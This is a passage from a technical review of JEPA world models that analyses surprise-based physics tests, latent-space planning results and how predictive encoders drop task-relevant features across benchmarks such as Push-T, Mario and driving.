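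LeWorldModel's encoder responds to colour in Push-T. Hristov and colleagues changed the colours of the frame the model had to predict while keeping every object in place, and the prediction error rose. They also repainted the block either in the agent's blue or in an orange chosen to change the pixels by the same amount. The error was higher for blue in 233 of 256 episodes. Since the model's prediction was identical in both cases, the difference came from how the encoder represented the recoloured frame. Maes and colleagues' non-significant result therefore doesn't show that LeWorldModel ignores colour.

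### Impossible or merely unusual

The spike in prediction error when an object teleports could mean that LeWorldModel has learned that objects persist and move along continuous paths, or only that large jumps are rare in the training recordings. Even a predictor that always forecasts no change would produce the spike. If the latent records position and a block normally moves 2 centimetres between frames, a jump of 40 centimetres multiplies that predictor's squared error by 400.

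Surprise can also be high when nothing impossible happens. In LeCun's example of a car at a fork, suppose the car goes left or right equally often and the latent representation encodes these outcomes as −1 and 1. A predictor trained on squared error will predict their average, 0, so both possible outcomes have an error of 1. If the car instead drives straight through the barrier between the roads, and this is encoded as 0, the impossible event causes no surprise.

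IntPhys doesn't settle whether a model's surprise reflects physical impossibility or just abrupt change. Its four-video design, which its successor shares, rules out a fixed preference for one outcome, but objects that vanish, teleport or change shape are also abrupt changes rarely seen in ordinary video. V-JEPA's failures on GRASP fit the second explanation, since an object can pass through another, or stay still when hit, without any sudden jump.

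Two kinds of control can distinguish a model that has learned physics from one that merely reacts to unusual video. One is a rare, abrupt event that obeys physics, such as a hard kick that sends a block across the table between two frames. The other is smooth motion that violates physics, such as a block that drifts across the table with nothing touching it. If a model has learned the relevant physics, its measured surprise should be higher for the drifting block than for an ordinary push, however gentle the drift.

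For models that receive actions, the same frame can be possible or impossible depending on the action. In Push-T, Hristov and colleagues kept the next frame fixed and gave LeWorldModel either the action that had produced it or the reverse. Reversing the action raised the mean error from 0.008 to about 0.25. Because the frame was the same, neither its appearance nor the size of the movement can explain the increase. This is good evidence that LeWorldModel has learned something about what actions do. DINO-WM's error also rose, though by a much smaller proportion.

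But the size of an error doesn't show what caused it. Shifting the colours of a Push-T frame by 60 degrees around the colour wheel moved no objects, yet it produced an error of about 0.90 in LeWorldModel, more than three times the error for the reversed action.

V-JEPA 2's prediction error can be high even when nothing happens in the video. Hristov and colleagues took clips from Physion++, a set of simulated physical interactions, and replaced each short window with one of its frames repeated throughout. The frozen versions had a higher average error than the originals, while shifting the colours of a whole window lowered the error. In this test the encoder processed the frames to be predicted along with the context, so the result may not hold when the model predicts from past frames alone.

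### A fall that should or shouldn't stop

Hristov and colleagues also ran a test that includes both kinds of control. In their simulation, a sphere falls towards a platform that is either solid or has an opening in the middle. The sphere either stops at the height of the platform or continues to a lower one. Stopping is abrupt and falling through is smooth, but stopping is physically possible only if the platform is solid, and falling through only if it has an opening. V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 of 48 frames, up to just before the sphere reached the platform, and had to predict the rest.

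| Platform | Sphere stops | Sphere falls on | Error for stopping minus error for falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | Lawful | Impossible | +0.0067 |
| Opening | Impossible | Lawful | +0.0069 |

Across 256 versions of the scene, stopping had the higher average error, by almost the same amount whether or not there was anything to stop the sphere. If the model's predictions had accounted for the platform, the difference should have been much smaller, or negative, when the platform was solid. Shifting the colours throughout the clip did not change the pattern.

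Hristov and colleagues then chose an error threshold on separate scenes and used it to label events as impossible. Accuracy was 80.7% with the opening and 27.1% with the solid platform, where the threshold labeled every lawful stop impossible. The average, 53.9%, combines two opposite results, though on its own it looks like weak but genuine detection of impossible events.

The same bias could explain part of V-JEPA's record on GRASP. A model whose surprise is higher when an object stops than when it falls will do well when an unsupported object hangs in the air and badly when an object falls through a solid one. V-JEPA scored 98.1% on support and showed no significant gain on solidity. This is only a possible explanation, since V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 are different models and the scenes also differ, but it makes the high support score weak evidence that V-JEPA had learned that objects fall without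 support.

The experiment doesn't show why stopping the sphere causes more error. A sphere that keeps falling comes to rest lower in the picture, where its latents may be easier to predict. The scenes also come from a single simulated set-up. V-JEPA 2 learned by filling in hidden patches, not by forecasting three seconds of video from one second.

Some of the problem may come from the latents used to compute surprise. Joseph and colleagues found that the IntPhys test worked better with latents from the middle layers of V-JEPA 2's encoder than with those from its final layers. They suggest that the middle layers link velocity more closely to the moving object, while the final layers serve the training objective and needn't preserve information about individual objects.

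## Planning and control as evidence

A surprise test only requires the model to score events that researchers have chosen. In planning, the model's forecasts help determine what a robot does next, so a bad forecast can send it the wrong way. Developers of action-conditioned JEPAs therefore rely heavily on planning results as evidence that their models have learned how actions affect the world.

### The planning loop

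LeWorldModel's planner starts with two images: the current frame and a picture of the goal, such as the T-shaped block lying in its target position. The encoder turns them into the latents $z_1$ and $z_g$. The planner then draws action sequences at random, and the predictor rolls each one forward from $z_1$ for $H$ steps. The cost of a sequence is the squared distance between the last predicted latent and the goal latent:

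$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2.$$

The planner uses the cross-entropy method to find an action sequence with a low cost. It samples a batch of sequences, keeps those with the lowest cost, and draws the next batch from a distribution with the mean and spread of their actions. After several rounds, the batches concentrate around sequences with a low predicted cost. When Balestriero and three co-authors timed LeWorldModel, the planner drew 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts for one plan. The agent carries out only the first few actions of the plan, then takes a new frame and plans again.

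*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that prediction errors can grow exponentially with the length of a rollout. If each step adds an error of 1 and magnifies the existing error by 10%, the total is about 6 after five steps and 57 after twenty. Replanning from a new frame limits the damage by removing the accumulated error.

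The cost function used for planning plays no part in training. According to *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), people have written it by hand after training in every JEPA world model deployed so far. A planning success rate therefore measures the combined performance of the encoder, the predictor, the distance used in the cost function, and the search.

### Near and distant goals

Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with PLDM and DINO-WM on four simulated tasks. On Push-T, its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's. It also beat DINO-WM there, even when DINO-WM received measurements of the agent's state as well as the image. LeWorldModel beat both models on Reacher, did slightly worse than DINO-WM on OGBench-Cube, and did worse than both in Two-Room, the simplest of the four tasks. It planned in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, because it describes each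 frame with about 200 times fewer vectors.

Success rates like these need a baseline, because some goals require almost no action. In the tests by Balestriero and his co-authors, the goal was usually the frame 25 steps later in the same recording. On OGBench-Cube, the original criterion is only that the cube is within 4 centimetres of its target, and an agent that did nothing met it in 42.7% of episodes. When the robot's hand also had to be in the right place, this fell to 2.7%. On ToolHang, in which a robot has to hang up a tool, LeWorldModel succeeded in 35.4% of episodes, but random actions succeeded in 26.0%. Push-T is a much more informative test, because random actions almost never succeed there.

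The distance to the goal matters even more. The same researchers started from the first frame of each recording and chose later and later frames as goals. The table gives success rates in per cent for LeWorldModel and their own model, LeWAM. Scene involves a cube, a drawer, a window and buttons, and Puzzle is a grid of buttons.

| Task | LeWorldModel, 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | LeWAM, 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
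|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 68.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 94.7 | 60.7 | 43.3 |
| Cube | 100.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 82.0 |
| Scene | 44.7 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 82.7 | 73.3 | 56.0 |
| Puzzle | 10.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 74.0 | 14.0 | 3.3 |

LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T falls almost to zero when the goal is four times as far away. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that its planning works only over short horizons. At 100 steps, LeWAM's average success rate is 46.2% and LeWorldModel's is 10.9%, but LeWAM also fails on Puzzle at that distance.

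### What LeWAM's gains come from

LeWAM's rise from 28.6% to 89.7% on contact tasks may not come entirely from a better world model, because LeWAM also changed how the planner finds its candidate actions. The network predicts latents and also learns a policy that generates actions like those in the recordings, given the recent frames, the goal image and the time remaining. The planner draws complete plans from this policy, adjusts each one in five small steps to reduce the predicted distance to the goal, and picks the best.

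Balestriero and his co-authors also ran the policy alone, without using the predictor to compare or adjust plans:

| Task | Policy alone (%) | Policy with planning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 82.7 | 97.3 |
| Scene | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| Puzzle | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Cube | 99.3 | 100.0 |

Planning raised LeWAM's average success rate from 87.5% to 93.8%, so imitating the recorded actions was enough for most of its success on these tasks. The improvement from planning, which is the part that depends on the forecasts, was large only on Push-T.

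The researchers also removed the policy and planned with the cross-entropy method, as LeWorldModel does. LeWAM then scored 84.0% on Push-T, against LeWorldModel's 92.4%, and 86.0% on Cube, against 63.8%. With the same search method, LeWAM's predictor and latent were therefore better on Cube but worse on Push-T. Much of the headline gain probably comes from better candidate plans. The planner also produced about 52 plans per second, compared with 1.6 for LeWorldModel.

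LeWAM succeeded in 30 of 90 trials across three tasks on a physical robot arm. The robot executed the policy without planning, so those trials did not test the model's forecasts.

### Robot arms and recorded driving

V-JEPA 2-AC plans movements for physical robot arms. Terver and colleagues report that it manipulated objects better than Octo, a model that produces robot actions directly from images and instructions. It planned greedily towards images of intermediate goals. A person who supplies a picture of the hand gripping a cup, then one of the cup in the air, has already worked out the order of the steps, so the planner only has to find the next movement. The result is evidence that forecasts from real camera images can guide an arm over short distances. It is much weaker evidence that the model could work out that an object must be gripped before it can be lifted.

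Terver and colleagues later retrained V-JEPA 2-AC, after correcting an error in its rollout loss, and compared it with DINO-WM and a model of their own. All three models learned from DROID, which contains recordings of real robot arms, and then planned in a kitchen simulator that was not in their training data. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded at placing objects 33.1% of the time, Terver and colleagues' model 30.7% and DINO-WM 21.7%. The success rates for reaching were 16.2%, 25.4% and 19.1%, respectively. The results varied too much between runs to support a firm ranking.

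They also tested the models on 16 videos of a real arm, without running the plans on an arm. The score measured how closely the planned actions matched those in the recording, so a plan that reached the goal by another route would lose points. V-JEPA 2-AC scored 42.9, DINO-WM 39.4 and Terver and colleagues' model 48.2.

In *AD-E2E-JEPA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to driving. Each model received two seconds of video from a car's front camera, with the real frame from four seconds later as its goal. It forecast the outcomes of 256 candidate trajectories, and the planner chose the one whose predicted latent was closest to the goal. The goals were about 20 metres away on average. The table shows results on 100 scenes for models trained on 10 hours of driving.

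| Model | Average final error (m) | Correct trajectory ranked first (%) | Time per scene (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 12.4 | 6 | 0.7 |
| DINO-WM | 3.9 | 40 | 91.8 |
| JEPA-WM | 4.0 | 45 | 101.0 |
| AD-E2E-JEPA, with rollout training | 3.5 | 34 | 0.8 |

JEPA-WM follows the design that Terver and colleagues recommend. AD-E2E-JEPA adds a trained layer that compresses the frozen encoder's output, which makes it about 100 times faster, and uses SIGReg to prevent collapse. After training on 70 hours of video, it chose from 8,192 trajectories and had an average error of 2.8 metres over the full set of 12,146 scenes.

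LeWorldModel's poor result may be partly due to how it was trained. Zhu and colleagues trained its large encoder from scratch with a batch size of 8, compared with 128 for AD-E2E-JEPA. SIGReg estimates the distribution of the latents from each batch, and eight examples give a very rough estimate.

Every model in the driving test chose from the same list of plans, so the test usefully separates ranking plans from searching for them. But a model only has to identify which camera movement turns the present view into the later one. It can do this mostly from the geometry of the road and buildings, without forecasting how other drivers would respond to a different manoeuvre. No car drove the chosen trajectories, and a real car would not have the image from four seconds ahead that the test provides. The latent distance also has no term for safety. On the full test set with 256 candidates, AD-E2E-JEPA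 scored 84.1 without the benchmark's safety penalties and 67.3 with them.

### Mario and the distant goal

In *LeMario*, Bai (2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel and trained it on 737,134 frames from 32 levels of Super Mario Bros., with the states of six buttons as the actions. Nearby frames often look almost the same, so even a forecast of no change can have a low prediction error. Bai therefore compared the model with that forecast and with the model's own predictions when it was given the real frames but shuffled actions. On episodes it had not trained on, the model used the actions and predicted five steps ahead more accurately than both baselines.

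Given images of nearby goals, the planner brought Mario to within two and five pixels of them. But when Bai moved the goal further into the level, Mario could not reliably jump over the first major obstacle. Adding intermediate goal images got him further but did not solve the problem. This suggests that the model could guide play over short stretches, although predicting outcomes, measuring the distance to the goal and searching for actions are all easier over a shorter stretch.

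A recording of a player clearing the obstacle would help locate the fault. The model is at fault if its forecast from the recorded button presses ends far from the real latent. The distance measure can be checked without the predictor by computing the distance to the goal from every real frame in the recording. If that distance doesn't fall as Mario advances, even perfect forecasts would mislead the planner. The search is at fault if it missed the recorded plan even though that plan scores better on the planner's objective than the one it chose.

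Two of these faults seem likely in a game like this. A goal image includes scenery, enemies and a timer as well as Mario, so two places far from the goal may look about equally unlike it. The search also has to find a series of button presses that gets Mario over an obstacle, and random sequences may rarely contain one. Both faults could occur even if the model had learned the effects of the buttons correctly.

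### Model, distance or search

In Two-Room, the distance measure was mainly at fault, since Singh's planner did far better when it compared decoded positions instead of latents. *Temporal-Distance JEPA* also replaces the distance measure, but keeps LeWorldModel's encoder, predictor and SIGReg. It learns a directed cost from the order of frames in the recordings, so going from A to B can have a different cost than going from B to A. The two should differ when, for example, Mario can drop off a ledge but can't jump back up. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* proposes S-JEPA, a model that also uses its training objective as its planning cost.

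Terver and colleagues tested four search methods with the same models and found that planning performance depended heavily on the method. Methods that follow the gradient of the cost did well on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks where a plan can approach the goal directly. They did very badly at two-dimensional navigation, where an agent behind a wall may have to move away from the goal to reach the door. There, they got stuck at plans that no small change could improve. The cross-entropy method did best overall.

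Planning can also fail because of the model. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* describes "physical representation laziness", in which SIGReg prevents collapse but the encoder still omits physical variables that planning needs. Training the encoder to predict such variables improved forecasts and planning success. Terver and colleagues saw a milder problem on Metaworld. Without joint measurements, the robot arm reached the area of the goal and then oscillated. They attribute this to the latent hardly changing with small movements.

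Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, separated prediction from search more directly. They used H-JEPA, a model that plans at three time scales, to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. They saved the simulator's full state at various moments, ran candidate plans from each saved state, and compared the predicted distance to the goal with the actual distance after each plan. Both distances were in latent space, so the test did not assess whether latent distance was a good measure of progress.

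The planner improved each plan by following the gradient of the predicted distance. In the first 10 steps, the real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, but the predicted error had fallen to 6.7. Most of the extra search had found plans whose error the model underestimated.

They then tested, in 300 situations, how well the model ranked eight plans from each of three sources. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the model ranked all eight correctly, and random guessing would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time.

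| Source of the plans | Rank correlation | Best plan picked (%) | Real error of the chosen plan | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0 | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Plans generated for the goal | 0.28 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The same frozen model ranked recorded actions moderately well but ranked optimised plans no better than chance. Part of the difference may be that eight optimised plans tend to be similar in quality, which makes them harder to rank. But that would not explain why the model's predictions were so much more optimistic for the optimised plans. The model ranked the recorded actions most accurately, but they led to the worst outcomes because nobody had chosen them with the goal in mind.

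An error that affects every candidate plan equally doesn't change their ranking. But a search that optimises the plans tends to find ones that score well because of the model's errors, so a planner can do worse with more computation.

Planning success also depends on chance. Liu, Fang and colleagues ran the original planner three times on the same 50 navigation tasks, changing only the random starting plans. It solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks in the three runs, and 92% of them at least once. A single failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the model's forecasts were good enough for the task.

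### What success requires

A model that ignored actions would predict the same outcome for every plan, so a planner could not use it to choose between them. LeWorldModel succeeded in 92.4% of Push-T episodes when the goal was 25 steps away, compared with 1.3% for random actions. This is strong evidence that its predictions depend on actions in roughly the right way, at least near the recorded data and over short distances.

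A planner can reach its goal with inaccurate forecasts if it replans after each action. Suppose a model predicts only 80% of the distance a push moves a ball, and the ball is 30 centimetres from its goal. The planner picks a push that the model predicts will move the ball 30 centimetres, but the ball rolls 37.5. Without replanning, it would stay 7.5 centimetres past the goal. Instead, the planner takes a new frame and pushes the ball back, which leaves it 1.9 centimetres short. The next push leaves it 0.5 centimetres past the goal. In this example, any model that gets the direction right and predicts more than half of the true effect will eventually bring the ball to its goal.

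Confounded forecasts can also lead to good decisions. In the earlier example of the slippery floor, the model predicts that a push will move the block with probability 0.84, but the correct figure for a planner is 0.60. If the block never moves without a push, pushing is better than doing nothing under either figure. The error changes the decision only when another option's probability of success falls between the two, such as a grip that works with probability 0.70.

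Successful planning also does not show that the latent tracks the right object. If the lamp never moves, a planner that matches the ball's shadow to the one in the goal image also puts the ball in the right place. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) says that the usefulness of these models depends on how well the latent captures "the causal structure of the task". A task may involve much less causal structure than the world around it. Klindt and colleagues assume correct transitions in their theorem on optimal planning, but benchmarks accept any plan that ends close enough to the goal.

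The most informative comparison would replace the predictor with the true simulator and keep the same encoder, distance and search. The simulator would run each candidate plan, and the encoder would encode the final frame. If the planner still failed, the predictor could not be the main cause of the failure. If it succeeded, the predictor's errors must have contributed to the original failure, either directly or because the search exploited them. Liu, Fang and colleagues did part of this by running finished plans in the simulator, but their search still used the learned model.

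Shuffling the actions, as Bai did, takes fewer resources and shows whether the predictor uses them at all. It is a weak test of accuracy, because a model that predicted only half the effect of every push would still do worse with shuffled actions.

Longer open-loop rollouts are more demanding because the model receives no new frames to correct its mistakes. The ball model above would be 20% short after one push and still 20% short after ten, so the gap in centimetres would keep growing. Terver and colleagues warn that even models with faithful long rollouts do not always plan well, which is a reason to report both rollout accuracy and planning performance. They also tested three models on two action sequences, starting from the same image of a robot hand at a cup. In one sequence the hand closed and moved up, and in the other it opened and moved up, so only the first should have lifted the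 cup. They judged that their own model predicted the effects of these actions better than V-JEPA 2-AC and DINO-WM, but they based this on decoded pictures of a single scene.

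## What latent prediction throws away

The loss that lets a JEPA's encoder discard details such as the leaves on a tree can also make it discard information that matters to a task. Several research groups have built simple scenes in which the encoder discards information about an object needed for planning, and have then changed the training so that the encoder keeps it. Because they built the scenes, they know exactly what the latent should contain.

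### A dot on a noisy background

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, trained JEPAs on 17-frame videos of a dot moving around a square. The action was the dot's displacement between frames. They overlaid each video with noise, either random pixels or a photograph, which either changed at every frame or stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos.

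A linear probe could read the dot's position from the predicted latents when the noise changed at every frame, but not when the noise stayed the same. Training on a million videos did not solve the problem, and neither did searching over 100 settings for each type and level of noise. A network trained to reconstruct pixels kept the dot's position with both kinds of noise, as long as the noise was at most 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

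An encoder can reach the lowest possible loss by copying some of the fixed noise pixels into the latent and ignoring the dot. The next frame contains the same noise, so its latent is identical, and the predictor only has to repeat its input to get zero prediction error. The VICReg penalties are also zero, because the noise differs between films, which makes the latents vary across a batch, and the pixels are independent, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated.

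An encoder that tracked the dot could also reach zero prediction error, since the action determines where the dot goes. But its predictor would first have to learn how actions move the dot, which is harder than copying. Sobal and colleagues call this a focus on slow features. They warn that a JEPA trained on dash-cam video might learn the patterns of the clouds and neglect the traffic.

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, give a more exact account for latents too small to hold everything. They prove that an ideally trained encoder keeps the set of features $S$ with the largest value of

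$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big),$$

where $Y_t(S)$ stands for the values of those features at time $t$ and $I$ is the number of bits the present values provide about the next ones. Suppose the latent has room for one bit. A background that is either light or dark, and never changes within a recording, provides one bit about its own next value. A switch that flips in 10% of steps provides about 0.53 bits, and a coin tossed afresh at every step provides none. The encoder keeps the background.

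Whether a feature counts as slow depends on the gap between frames, because a feature that hardly changes in one step may change a lot in twenty. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a JEPA trained on the video game Pong kept the score, which rarely changes, and suppressed the ball. Levy and colleagues use this dependence on the frame gap to explain that result.

### Two balls

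In the bouncing-ball test from *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, a white ball moves on its own and bounces off the walls, while a red ball moves only when the agent acts. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one, so a planner needs the positions of both balls.

LeWorldModel's latents represented only the white ball. A nonlinear probe recovered its position almost perfectly ($r$ = 0.9999) but could hardly recover the red ball's ($r$ = 0.06). The latents varied widely from frame to frame, so SIGReg had prevented collapse as intended. When the target was four steps away, the planner succeeded in 1.1% of episodes.

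Slowness can't explain this choice, because the white ball keeps moving. The result also goes against a suggestion by Levy and colleagues, which they had not tested with real actions, that giving the predictor actions should favour the features an agent affects. The order in which the network learns may explain the result. If actions start out with no influence on the forecasts in this small version, as in the standard LeWorldModel, the red ball's movements are unpredictable at first, while the white ball's can be predicted from recent frames. The encoder might therefore drop the red ball before the predictor has learned what the actions do.

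The repair is a second small network that has to recover the balls' bounding boxes from the latent during training. Each box $b_i$ consists of four numbers, two for its centre and two for its width and height. When several white balls look identical, any ordering of their boxes is arbitrary, so the target is a sum over the balls,

$$\sum_i \left[\cos(W^\top b_i),\ \sin(W^\top b_i)\right],$$

which is the same in any order. $W$ is a fixed matrix of frequencies, which gives the network its name, the Fourier auxiliary head. The planner doesn't use the head. The table gives success rates in per cent.

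| White balls | LeWorldModel, 4 steps | With Fourier head, 4 steps | LeWorldModel, 8 steps | With Fourier head, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 92.4 | 0.0 | 62.1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 29.4 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 67.2 | 0.4 | 13.0 |

Most of the gain comes from the position labels, not the Fourier sum. With three white balls, a head trained on the boxes in a fixed order already reached 76.8%. When there were one or three white balls, they became slightly harder to read from the latent. Success rose by only 2 to 5 percentage points on Push-T, Two-Room, Reacher and OGBench-Cube, where plain LeWorldModel already worked.

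### Two outcomes with one latent

An encoder can also represent an object but lose how an action changes it. Suppose action −1 pushes a block from the middle of a table to the left, and action +1 pushes it to the right. If the encoder gives both outcomes the same latent $c$, the predictor can output $c$ after either push with zero error. A planner whose goal is an image of the block on the left would then rate both pushes equally. SIGReg need not prevent this, because the latents can still vary with other things, such as the colour of the table.

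*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* analyses a remedy from PLDM's loss, inverse dynamics, which trains a small network to recover the action from two successive latents. In the example, this network receives the same two latents whichever push occurred, so it has to give a single answer $b$. If a fraction $p$ of the pushes are $a_1$ and the rest are $a_2$, its average squared error is

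$$p(b-a_1)^2 + (1-p)(b-a_2)^2 = (b-\bar a)^2 + p(1-p)(a_1-a_2)^2,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average action. The best answer is $b = \bar a$, but the last term remains whatever the answer. When left and right pushes are equally common, it is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 2^2 = 1$. Training can remove this error only by changing the encoder so that the two outcomes get different latents. If 99% of the pushes go right, the penalty drops to about 0.04, so the method works best on recordings with varied actions.

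Some actions have no visible effect in the images. If the block is jammed between two walls, neither push moves it, so no encoder could reveal which push occurred. A more general formula in the paper separates this ambiguity from the information that the encoder removes.

The proof shows that a model can merge outcomes and still have zero prediction error. It does not show that training produces such a model. To test the remedy, the researchers rendered the same recordings of Push-T in 24 different appearances, keeping one appearance throughout each recording. The motion was the same as in a version with a single appearance. They did the same for three other tasks. The table gives planning success in per cent.

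| Task | Appearances | LeWorldModel | With action recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1 | 72.2 | 87.5 |
| Push-T | 24 | 9.1 | 77.2 |
| Two-Room | 1 | 88.5 | 91.1 |
| Two-Room | 36 | 53.2 | 97.3 |
| OGBench-Cube | 1 | 60.9 | 71.1 |
| OGBench-Cube | 24 | 60.7 | 75.4 |
| Reacher | 1 or 24 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

An appearance that is fixed within a recording but differs between recordings is like the fixed background behind Sobal's dot, so it is trivial to predict. This fits the large drop in performance on Push-T and Two-Room, although plain LeWorldModel's performance barely fell on OGBench-Cube.

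Two controls on Push-T show that the action term works by changing the encoder. Success fell from 75.5% to 21.1% when the researchers stopped the term's error from reaching the encoder, and to 9.4% when they paired latents with the wrong actions. The size of the benefit also depended on how the 24 appearances happened to be assigned to recordings. Across different assignments, plain LeWorldModel's success ranged from 5.6% to 61.2%, while the version with action recovery stayed between 74.2% and 78.4%.

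The researchers did not directly measure whether the trained encoders had merged outcomes, so the link between the proof and the planning results is plausible but unconfirmed. Adding the action term also didn't make the latent independent of appearance. With appearances the model had never seen, the success rate was 13.4% with the term and 4.2% without it.

### Action effects under visual noise

In *AVL-JEPA*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure "causal dynamics information collapse", meaning that a model predicts nearly the same latent change for actions with different physical effects. To measure it, they ran the same 12 action sequences from each of 100 saved states of the Two-Room simulator. For every pair of sequences, they compared the distance between the predicted latent changes with the distance between the real changes in position. The rank correlation between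 the two distances was 0.35 for LeWorldModel.

The repair trains LeWorldModel in two stages. The first adds a network that recovers the action from the current latent and the change in it. This network subtracts the output it would give for no change, which makes it harder to guess the action from the current latent alone. In the second stage, some current frames contain faint random noise, but the model must still predict the latent of the clean next frame. The action network is frozen, but its error continues to train the encoder. Without that error, the encoder could make the latents of clean and noisy frames agree by discarding information.

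The rank correlation rose to 0.51 after the first stage and 0.53 after the second. The table shows the planning success rate, in per cent, on clean images and on images with noise several times stronger than in training.

| Training | Push-T, clean | Push-T, noisy | Cube, clean | Cube, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 96.0 | 15.3 | 73.2 | 52.6 |
| Action recovery only | 95.5 | 10.0 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
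| Noise training only | 91.6 | 31.3 | 72.4 | 68.0 |
| Both (AVL-JEPA) | 96.0 | 81.5 | 78.2 | 72.7 |

On noisy Push-T, neither stage alone performed nearly as well as the two combined. On clean images, AVL-JEPA did better than LeWorldModel in Two-Room (93.2% against 88.4%) and slightly worse on Reacher. Its gain on clean Cube images was smaller than the spread between evaluation runs.

"Collapse" seems too strong a word for the Push-T result. A model that succeeds in 96% of clean episodes must have kept enough information about what its actions do. The noisy results show that the encoder's representation of a scene is fragile, which is different from having discarded the scene's contents. These results also cast doubt on part of the earlier evidence for action recovery. Plain LeWorldModel scored only 72.2% on single-appearance Push-T in that experiment, so some of the 15-point gain there may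 come from a weakly trained baseline. The much larger gain with 24 appearances is harder to explain this way.

Another test by Qiao and colleagues supports their diagnosis better. In Two-Room, they deleted the directions along which predicted changes differed most between action sequences, then used each model to pick the sequence with the largest predicted effect. This worsened AVL-JEPA's picks more than deleting random directions did. LeWorldModel's picks improved slightly after 20 directions were deleted, which suggests that its largest predicted differences had little to do with where the agent would end up.

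### What the agent doesn't control

An encoder can satisfy the action term by keeping only the information needed to recover the action. In Push-T, the agent's own movement is usually enough, so the encoder could leave out the block. The planning results suggest that it does represent the block, but the action term does even less to preserve information about things the agent never affects.

Sobal and colleagues saw this in a video of three dots. The actions moved one dot, another moved at random, and the third stayed still. The numbers are the typical error in reading each dot's position, in a square with sides of length 1.

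| Training | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Action recovery with prediction, no VICReg | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The JEPA kept the stationary dot and action recovery kept the controlled one. Only reconstruction kept both.

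Karmann and colleagues found much the same in a game where the player makes a dinosaur jump over cactuses. They compared LeWorldModel with their own MotionJEPA, which aims to make the latent capture visual changes, and with SMWM, which relies on recovering actions to prevent collapse. In their table, an error of about 1 appears to mean that predictions from the latent are no better than guessing the average.

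| Feature | LeWorldModel | SMWM | MotionJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinosaur | 0.995 | 0.092 | 0.051 |
| Cactuses | 0.856 | 0.839 | 0.243 |
| Clouds | 0.251 | 1.002 | 0.040 |
| Hearts | 0.017 | 0.933 | 0.007 |

The player can't move the cactuses but needs to know where they are, and both LeWorldModel and SMWM largely failed to encode them. Combining SIGReg with action recovery might preserve the dinosaur and the clouds, but neither term specifically rewards encoding the cactuses.

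Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, isolated this case with a visual cue that determined which action would earn a reward but changed at random, outside the agent's influence. Four training methods that didn't use the reward, including an action-conditioned JEPA and an inverse-dynamics version, all lost the cue. A linear probe recovered it with an accuracy of about 0.51, where guessing gives 0.5. A version that also learned from the reward kept the cue perfectly and dropped the irrelevant features, while reconstruction kept all features, relevant or not.

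Levy and colleagues argue that a JEPA can retain a feature it cannot predict if that feature helps to predict something else. Nobody can predict from a single frame when a traffic light will change, but the light helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will set off. Dropping the light from the latent therefore makes the cyclist harder to forecast, which can add more error than keeping the light would. They tested this with two pictures side by side and a light whose next colour was always random. The more the light influenced which picture would be replaced next, the more accurately probes could read it from the latent. Pendharkar's cue affected only the reward, which was not in the images, so encoding it would not have helped to predict them. These experiments used latents of three numbers, and Levy and colleagues claim only the direction of the effect, not its size in a large model.

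### Training with the physical state

A simulator can supply the state of every object, whether or not the agent controls it. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-x*, use this during training. A second encoder turns the shape, size and pose of each object, together with the pose of the robot's hand, into a latent of the same size as the one for images. A single predictor then works from either kind of latent, and each forecast has to match the next latent of both kinds:

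$$\sum_{m,n \in \{o,s\}} \lVert g(Z_t^m, a_t) - z_{t+1}^n \rVert^2.$$

Here $o$ stands for images, $s$ for physical states, $Z_t^m$ for the recent history of latents, $a_t$ for the action and $g$ for the predictor. The model discards the physical encoder after training and plans from images alone.

Wen and colleagues trained one model on 22 kinds of tabletop scene. To test the encoder separately from its original predictor, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor. They then ran the new predictor forward for 20 steps and divided its error by the error from predicting no change. The ratio was 0.361 for the image-only model and 0.104 for JEPA-x. Success in controlling the robot rose from 53.6% to 78.2%.

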